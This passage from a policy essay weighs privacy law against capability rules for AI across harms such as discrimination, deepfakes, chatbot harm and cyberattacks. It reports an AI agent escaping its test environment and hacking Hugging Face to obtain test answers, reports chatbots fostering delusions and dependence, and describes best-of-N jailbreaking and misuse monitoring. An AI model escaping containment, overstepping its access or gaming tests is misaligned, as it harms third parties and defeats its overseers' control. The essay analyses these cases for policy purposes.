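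In Salvi's experiment, GPT-4 received the personal facts in its prompt rather than in training. A law that kept such facts away from scammers and political campaigns could therefore make their messages less persuasive without any change to the model. Scammers and campaigns could still use the same model to send everyone an untargeted message.

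## Both approaches tested on the same eight harms

Most harms from AI happen in several steps, and any one law can act on only some of those steps. A fair comparison therefore takes one harm at a time and uses the strongest plausible version of each approach.

The privacy law in this comparison has firm limits of the kind Solove and Kak want. Companies may not collect, keep, sell or reuse personal data beyond what a service requires, the same limits bind the government, and individuals can sue. The capability rule requires developers to test a new model before using it, even internally, to adopt safeguards that match the results, and to get official permission before releasing it. Both laws have competent, well-funded regulators. Bans on particular applications go in the last column, whichever statute contains them, because otherwise a privacy law could be credited with preventing all eight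 harms just by banning each one by name.

| Harm | How it happens | Strongest privacy rule | Strongest capability rule | Left for other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring or credit | A model learns from past decisions and scores an applicant; the company follows the score | Partial: keeps unrelated data out of the score and lets the applicant see an explanation | Almost no effect: a simple formula can discriminate | Anti-discrimination, employment and lending law |
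| Mass surveillance | An agency collects or buys records; a model links them to names; officials act on the profiles | Strong, if it binds the government: there is less to search | Weak: the work needs only ordinary skills | Warrants, limits on live face recognition |
| Sexual deepfakes | Someone finds a photo; a system makes a sexual version; someone shares it | Partial: stops companies from processing the photo without consent, but not people using a tool at home | Partial: safeguards can block the image, but thresholds miss small models | Bans on the tools, criminal law, removal duties for platforms |
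| Personalised fraud | A criminal gathers facts or a voice sample; a model writes or speaks the message; the victim pays | Partial: fewer facts for sale | Weak: the message may look harmless | Criminal law, duties for banks and advertising platforms |
| Chatbot harm to vulnerable users | A user confides in a chatbot; it encourages a delusion or gives dangerous advice; the user acts on it | Weak: limits what the company remembers and reuses | Partial: tests can simulate vulnerable users | Consumer protection, product liability |
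| Cyberattacks | A model finds a flaw; an attacker uses it to break in, then steals data or disables the system | Weak: less personal data to steal | Strong for the newest models, weaker for published ones | Criminal law, security standards, faster updates |
| Biological weapons | A model supplies missing knowledge; someone obtains materials, makes a pathogen and releases it | Almost no effect | Strong for the newest models, weaker for published ones | Screening of DNA orders, laboratory controls, public health |
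| Loss of human control | A developer gives a model a hard task; the model takes a forbidden route and acts outside its test environment | Almost no effect | Strong, if it applies before internal use | Liability to third parties, security standards |

### Discrimination, surveillance, fraud and biological weapons

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries the database's editors added from May to July. These include an allegation that Eightfold's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants, and another that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately selected employees on protected leave.

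Data rights would help the job applicants, who could at least find out that they had a score. They would help Meta's employees less, because an employer has to know who is on leave. A privacy law might keep that fact out of the layoff calculation, but a model that used recent output would still rank many of these people low because they had been away. Employment law deals with the result, however the company reached it.

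Privacy law is much better suited to surveillance. In late September the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured a former California police officer who reportedly used a network of number-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. He pleaded guilty to illegally searching police databases, so criminal law worked, but only after the harm was done. If the police had deleted innocent drivers' records within a day or two, he would have had little to search. A capability test would not have helped, because the police wanted the system to read number plates.

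Privacy law can also make some kinds of fraud harder. Atherton lists a case in which scammers extorted $13,000 from a Washington man, reportedly by imitating his daughter's voice. They had to know something about the family, and a law that severely restricted the trade in such facts would have hindered them. But a man in Somerset reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a fake Facebook video of Martin Lewis, a well-known British financial journalist, promoting cryptocurrency. Those scammers didn't need to know anything about their victim. An earlier roundup by Atherton, covering November 2025 to January 2026, describes impersonation for profit as the largest thread, especially investment scams of this sort. Rules that make platforms check who is advertising would work better against these scams than either privacy law or capability rules.

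Biological weapons are the clearest case against replacing capability rules with privacy law, because limits on data about people barely restrict knowledge of pathogens. Even without capability rules, though, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests.

### Grok and the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes

Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). After an international outcry, X blocked Grok from undressing real people.

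European privacy law already applied to this. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, and a company that alters it at a user's request is processing it. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity may protect the user, but not the company. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February. The law applied but did not prevent the harm, which a supporter of the replacement claim could reasonably call a failure of enforcement.

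Rules for frontier models did not fit the case. Using AI to undress someone in a photograph is not one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice, and the harm falls far short of the deaths or billion-dollar losses that California's law covers. Small image models can also do it, so a compute threshold would miss many of the tools.

The EU responded by adding a prohibition to the AI Act. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led the European Parliament's work on that package of amendments. Since 2 December, nobody may sell, put into service or use in the EU an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given,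 specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent. The maximum fines match those for the Act's ban on scraping faces.

An ordinary image editor can also undress people if its developer does nothing to stop it. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. This requirement changes the product and makes the ban hard to classify. The consent test comes from privacy law, but the ban depends on what a system can produce, as a capability rule does. It also prohibits a particular use. Unlike the frontier laws, it applies to models of any size.

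The ban's effect is uncertain. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. A few days is too short to judge a law, but operators with no European office could ignore the ban's fines, as Clearview has ignored the fines against it.

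The European Commission is therefore also pressuring companies it can reach. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, it announces requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading. These requests rely on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. This combination looks more promising than fines alone, because most people find the apps through stores and search engines.

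Researchers who tracked 821 deepfake attacks linked most of them to Grok (Tom's Guide, *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, 2026). If one popular tool accounts for so much abuse, safeguards in that tool can prevent much of it, even if some users move elsewhere.

No rule on companies will stop a teenager who runs a published image model on his own laptop. Atherton lists cases at schools in Tasmania, Texas and Illinois. In such cases, the main protection is the law on making and sharing the images. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made publishing them a crime, and Atherton lists two cases under it, one involving hundreds of albums.

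### The state lawsuits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan attacks. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

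OpenAI disputes the states' allegations. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's response that the version for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm and violent content, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The average is a weak defence, because the lawsuits concern a small number of people who may have used ChatGPT very differently. But no court has yet tested the states' allegations.

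Arizona's complaint comes closest to a privacy case. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. A strict privacy law could stop OpenAI from keeping what teenagers confide or using it to hold their attention, but a chatbot with no memory could still give lethal advice in a single conversation.

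Privacy regulators have nevertheless acted on such harms. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, the companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. That was more than three years before the American states sued OpenAI. The regulator could act early because every chatbot processes personal data, but its legal tools were consent, age checks and transparency. A company could meet all of these requirements and still offer a chatbot that agrees with a user's paranoid beliefs.

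Research on the chatbot Replika suggests that privacy law alone would leave many harms unaddressed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community of Replika users. Privacy violations were one of six kinds of harm the researchers found. The others included verbal abuse, misinformation and encouragement of self-harm.

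Developers can test for this behaviour with INTIMA, a set of 368 prompts that Stanford HAI also describes. It checks whether a model encourages emotional dependence or keeps some distance, for instance by suggesting that the user talk to another person. The four models in the study encouraged dependence more often than they kept their distance. The balance differed between developers' models, which suggests it depends partly on design choices.

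A regulator could require tests like these before release, with enough simulated conversations to catch rare failures. These tests are capability evaluations in the broad sense, but the amount of computation used to train a model should not determine whether they are required. An older model that tends to agree with users can harm a lonely person more than a more capable model without that tendency. One of Atherton's entries concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

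Consumer protection law avoids the problem of thresholds. The states don't have to show that OpenAI misused data or that its model was unusually capable, only that it deceived or harmed consumers in ways their statutes forbid. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Meta's recent settlement with nearly every state had similar terms. In August, Levy reports, the company agreed to pay $18 billion and adopt stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

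This approach has two weaknesses. It usually begins after people have been hurt, and a settlement binds only one company. OpenAI says it would prefer policies that apply to the whole industry. Mandatory tests would partly address these weaknesses. Meanwhile, the states are stretching consumer law a long way. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also object to what OpenAI's models can do to other people's computers.

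### The break-in at Hugging Face

That complaint has some basis. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards to see their full abilities, according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The AI agent found an unexpected way out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

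The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but it had found no evidence of changes to its public models. It was still investigating whether the break-in had affected customers' data.

The incident shows that privacy law can apply to a cyberattack without preventing it. If the datasets contained Europeans' personal data, the GDPR would have required Hugging Face to protect them properly and probably to report the breach. These duties are sensible, but they fall mainly on the victim. OpenAI could have followed every rule on using personal data in training and still run the same test.

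A capability rule would have applied to OpenAI only if it covered models before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A licensing system that began at release would not have covered that model, but the SAFE AI Act might have, because it would make developers test models before internal use.

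The incident should also trouble supporters of mandatory testing, since it happened during the kind of test they want. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that the testing was "totally normal" and that the models had become powerful enough for a failure to affect real systems. He thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper, of Harvard, was surprised that the company had not already been monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions. A law that requires more testing also needs rules for containing and monitoring the models during the tests.

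Experts disagreed over whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, thought it had done what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. On Woodward's view, the law may need only better security standards and liability for careless testing. But if Hobbhahn is right, developers can't rely on a model to stay within the limits they set, and need controls that work when it doesn't. OpenAI's later account supports Hobbhahn's view. The company first treated the break-in as a security problem, then concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

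Most AI-enabled attacks begin with a person who wants to break in. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. Of these, 80 are from 2025 and 177 are from 2026, up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%).

These figures support the concern about capabilities, but they don't show how many attacks a rule for frontier models would prevent. In 170 of the 289 cases, the reports don't name the model. Some attackers may have used an older or open model that the rule would not cover. Against those attacks, faster repairs and ordinary computer security would help more.

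### How many incidents involve personal data

The case for starting with privacy law would be much stronger if nearly all recorded harms involved personal data. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to classify these harms. It draws on a journalist-run repository of AI incidents and controversies, which held 1,049 cases in August 2023. The repository's editors had tagged 364 of these as privacy issues. The researchers kept 310 after removing cases that involved no AI or no real privacy risk to users.

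To check for cases the editors had missed, the researchers read a random sample of 69 of the 685 untagged cases and found privacy risks in 11, which brought their collection to 321. AI had created or worsened the privacy risk in 298 of these (92.8%). Surveillance was the most common risk, with 150 cases, followed by identification, with 124. In 102 of the surveillance cases, the problem was cameras, microphones and other devices gathering data in more places.

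The 92.8% is easy to misread. It is a share of *privacy* incidents, so it doesn't mean that 93% of AI harms involve privacy. The check on untagged cases allows a rough estimate of that larger share. If 11 in 69 holds for all 685, about 109 of them involve privacy, and the total is

310 + 109 = 419 of 1,049 cases, or about 40%.

The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 35% to 47%. Privacy law could not have prevented all of these cases, because Lee and colleagues use a broad definition that includes deepfake pornography and imitations of celebrities' voices. The cases also predate most of the recent problems with chatbots and agents.

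The AI Incident Database gives a more recent picture. Atherton sorts the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 into ten groups:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 |
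| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Government power and civil rights | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

The share of entries that involve personal data depends on which groups are counted. The groups on privacy and government power make up 14% of the entries. Adding scams, sexual images and employment raises the share to 43%, and also adding political fakes, most of which depict real people, raises it to 60%. Even the narrowest count is imprecise, because the privacy group includes a fake picture that reportedly misled South Korean authorities looking for an escaped wolf.

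The numbers also depend on where the editors look, and Atherton warns readers not to treat them as a measure of how often harms occur. At least 14 of the 25 political entries come from Kosovo, because Atherton decided to search the local press there. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but notes that it is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects news reports in several languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

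Companies' own records can be even larger. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites Axios reporting that OpenAI and other developers had logged at least tens of thousands of incidents involving agents. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, but a public archive that added 11 entries on agents in three months was plainly missing most of the incidents developers knew about.

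Quiet harms are also missing. If a model unfairly rejects a woman's job application, she will seldom find out, so no journalist writes about her. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database, warns that it can't capture harms that build up across many events. Incident collections are useful for learning how things go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs.

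### Why counting does not settle priority

Even a perfect count would leave out severity. Suppose everyday misuse of personal data causes 10,000 incidents a year, each doing one unit of harm, and a disaster caused by a highly capable model would do a billion units. The expected harm from each is

frequency per year × harm per incident.

The everyday incidents cause 10,000 units of harm a year. If the disaster has a one-in-ten-million chance of happening in any year, its expected harm is 100 units a year, a hundredth of the everyday total. If the chance is one in ten thousand, its expected harm is 100,000 units a year, ten times the everyday total. The two are equal when the chance is one in 100,000.

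Past incidents can't show which probability is right. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 99.9999% at the lower probability and still 99.9% at the higher one. None of Atherton's ten groups is about biological weapons, but that would be likely whether the danger was negligible or serious.

Which law should take priority also depends on how much harm each would prevent. If the privacy law stopped 30% of the everyday incidents, it would prevent 3,000 units of harm a year. A capability law that cut the risk of disaster by a tenth would prevent 10 units at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher one. Someone who thinks the disaster is fairly likely may still prefer privacy law if capability rules seem unlikely to work.

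Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning because nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster reliably enough to base policy on it. They are right that a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any law. But leaving the disaster out of the calculation sets its probability at zero, which is also an estimate. Tests of what models can do, and near misses such as the one at Hugging Face, provide some evidence, though people interpret it very differently.

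The figure for everyday harm is also uncertain, and probably too low, because many people never learn that a model misjudged them. If the true number were a million incidents a year, they would outweigh even the one-in-ten-thousand disaster by ten to one.

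## Where privacy rules and capability rules conflict

A legislature could pass both privacy rules and capability rules, as the EU has done. Companies would then have to follow both, but some safety measures use personal data that a strict privacy law would stop them from collecting or keeping.

### Reading conversations to catch misuse

A developer can check each request as it arrives and store nothing. This protects users' privacy well, but the developer will miss attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Anyone who saw all 300 requests together would recognise an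 attack, even though each may look harmless on its own.

In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when businesses use its most capable models. Some of these businesses previously had "zero data retention", where the developer stores nothing after the model answers. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

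The civil liberties group EFF (2025) expects police and private litigants to ask for such data once they exist, and is especially concerned about orders to search everyone's records for a particular phrase. It also thinks that without privacy protections, people will avoid asking chatbots about abortion pills or abusive relationships.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, they obtained an order from a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, requiring the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required it. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats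 contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under a deal between the two sides, but it still had to keep much of what it had already saved. The deal exempted data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

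OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but a judge suspended that practice for more than four months. The order shows the limits of promising to delete data quickly, though it had nothing to do with safety monitoring. Business customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data.

In response to such concerns, Anthropic says the threat is real. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some attackers had stolen a legitimate customer's login details, so monitoring can protect customers as well as the public. This is a good argument for keeping some records of how people use the most dangerous models, but a much weaker one for keeping every conversation with every chatbot.

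Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept, and the two companies have since designed alternatives. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers.

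| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | In the customer's own cloud account, if it wants | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the category and severity |
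| Whether the developer's staff can read a flagged conversation | Yes, approved reviewers can | Not if the customer chooses fully automated review | Not unless the customer shares it |

These designs remove much of the conflict, but each has a weakness. An alert that goes only to the customer is useless if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened and could suspend the account, but because it can't see the conversation, it might suspend an innocent company. OpenAI also makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report such material.

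Both systems are also designed for organisations. Someone using a chatbot at home has no cloud account or security team, and Anthropic already keeps consumers' conversations. For these users, the most useful protection may be a strict limit on how their conversations are reused. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, compares how five chatbot services may use conversations for training, human review and advertising, and identifies where their protections fall short of what users would expect. Using safety logs only for safety would not make monitoring less effective.

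If the new designs work, they could also change what the GDPR permits. Legitimate interest, as a legal basis, covers only necessary processing, so a developer will find it harder to justify logs that its staff can read if a competitor detects misuse without such logs.

### Warning the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. DW reports that five of the victims were children at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then decided not to tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

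*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting her, and would have broken no American law if the events had taken place in the United States. But privacy law probably would not have prevented a warning. American law lets companies disclose messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The GDPR's preamble treats reporting threats to public security as a legitimate interest.

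British Columbia's negligence suit against OpenAI alleges that the reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and their families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

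A duty to warn, which the case seems to support, would also expose many harmless people to scrutiny. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A system that catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others, would flag 900 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers could rule out most of the 50,000, but only by reading their conversations. If reviewers misjudged a short story or an angry joke, the police might visit the person who wrote it.

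Companies that fear lawsuits for staying silent, but not for reporting too much, will tend to report more. OpenAI has already loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary says the company would now refer the shooter's first account. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for judging the number of referrals. Knowing how many conversations reviewers read and how often the police found a real threat would be more informative. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

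The public has objected both when OpenAI said it would report users and when it failed to. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction after the company disclosed that it might pass threatening conversations to the police. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Sam Altman apologised for not having done so. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada questioned how far the state should compel private companies to work for it. In the United States this is partly a constitutional problem, because courts may treat a company that searches on the government's orders as the government's agent. American law on child sexual abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them.

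Canada's government has proposed a compromise in Bill C-34, introduced in June. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, explains that companies would not have to report users to the police, but would have to publish any criteria they use for reporting and the number and circumstances of their reports. After five years, a review would consider whether reporting should become compulsory. Geist, a law professor, supports this part of the bill. He opposes compulsory reporting because he thinks it would encourage corporate surveillance.

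Bill C-34 would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a person can respond. The chatbot could do this without storing the conversation or identifying anyone. This would help some people in distress, but it would not stop a determined attacker. The police need to know who the attacker is to stop them, so any useful warning to the police must reveal the user's identity.

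### Checking who users are

A developer that wants to reserve its models' most dangerous abilities for defenders has to know who its users are. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says individuals need a paid account, a physical security key and an identity check. Biometric Update reports that the check includes government identification and that an outside company, Persona, carries it out.

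Anthropic makes a similar distinction between users for both biology and cybersecurity. Its Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in both fields. Restricting Mythos to trusted users makes sense only if Anthropic checks who they are, much as NTI proposes for specialised biology tools.

These checks create new collections of personal data. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, said that a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which had been used to check ages. A list of people who study computer viruses or pathogens would be even more attractive to a foreign intelligence service. The checks also exclude people. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and a researcher who hides her name from her own government may not want to send her passport to anyone.

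Verification mistakes can be hard to challenge. OpenAI admits that a technical problem in its verification process caused some accounts to lose access. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. If losing access seriously damaged a European security consultant's work, she might argue that the removal was an automated decision under Article 22 and that OpenAI owed her an explanation.

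One solution is to separate the identity check from the use of the model. A trusted organisation could check the consultant's passport and job, then issue her a digital credential that proves to the developer she passed without revealing her name. The credential could also produce the same code each time she visited that developer, and a different code for every other developer, so a developer could ban her permanently without knowing who she was. People could still lend or sell their credentials, but developers wouldn't have to hold copies of their passports.

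Such a permanent ban might have kept the Tumbler Ridge shooter from opening a second account, but it would have required every ChatGPT user to get a credential, including people who only want a recipe. Geist makes a similar objection to Canada's planned age limit for social media, which would require checking everyone's age to identify those under 16. The loss of privacy is much easier to justify when only people who want access to dangerous capabilities are checked.

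### Using sensitive data to find bias

Limits on sensitive data can prevent auditors from testing a model for discrimination. American lenders have long faced this problem, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about race except on mortgage applications. Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead.

Estimates of which applicants belong to a minority can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 70% of 8,000 majority applicants and 50% of 2,000 minority applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the estimates identify 75% of the minority applicants but also misclassify 5% of the majority as minority, the measured approval rates will be about 69% and 54%. The gap will appear to be less than 15 points, and a regulator might consider the lender's model acceptable when it isn't.

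Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict and record access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the companies that use them.

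Better design can reduce this conflict considerably. An independent auditor could hold the ethnicity data, receive the lender's decisions under code numbers and return only the approval rate for each group. The lender would never learn any applicant's ethnicity. Very small groups need extra care, because a rate for three people may reveal what happened to each of them.

This conflict mostly concerns rules on uses of AI such as lending and hiring. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon don't require data on anyone's ethnicity or medical history, so privacy law seldom restricts them.

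### Where the rules help each other

Good records of training data help developers both protect privacy and limit dangerous capabilities. A developer that indexes the source of each document can find a woman's forum posts when she asks for their removal. It can use the same index to find papers on making viruses more contagious and leave them out of the next model's training data. The public summary of training data that the AI Act requires is too general for either task, but regulators could inspect the full index privately.

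Security rules overlap even more. Both the GDPR and the AI Act's rules for the most capable models require protection against theft, and many of the measures are the same, such as limiting who has access and recording what they do. If a model has memorised personal data, the theft of its weights may also be a personal data breach. The developer would then normally have to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours, even if the model was too small for those AI Act rules.

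Limits on what an AI agent can access also serve both aims. An agent that books a dental appointment needs the user's calendar but not her inbox. Keeping it out of the inbox protects the people who write to her and reduces the damage an attacker could do by taking over the agent. But privacy law won't always require such limits, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Regulators could also investigate together. Data protection authorities can already demand documents from companies and inspect their premises, but few have much experience of testing advanced models. The AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation of some high-risk systems, and have a system tested if the documents are not enough. Extending this to frontier models would let one authority examine the logs while another tested the safeguards. An outside inspector could compare Anthropic's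 access log with its flagged conversations to check that reviewers had opened only those they were allowed to read.

An agency could use a joint safety investigation to get around privacy law by obtaining users' conversations that it would otherwise need a warrant to read. Legislators could prevent this by letting regulators freely share what they learn about a company, but requiring a court's approval before they share users' conversations.
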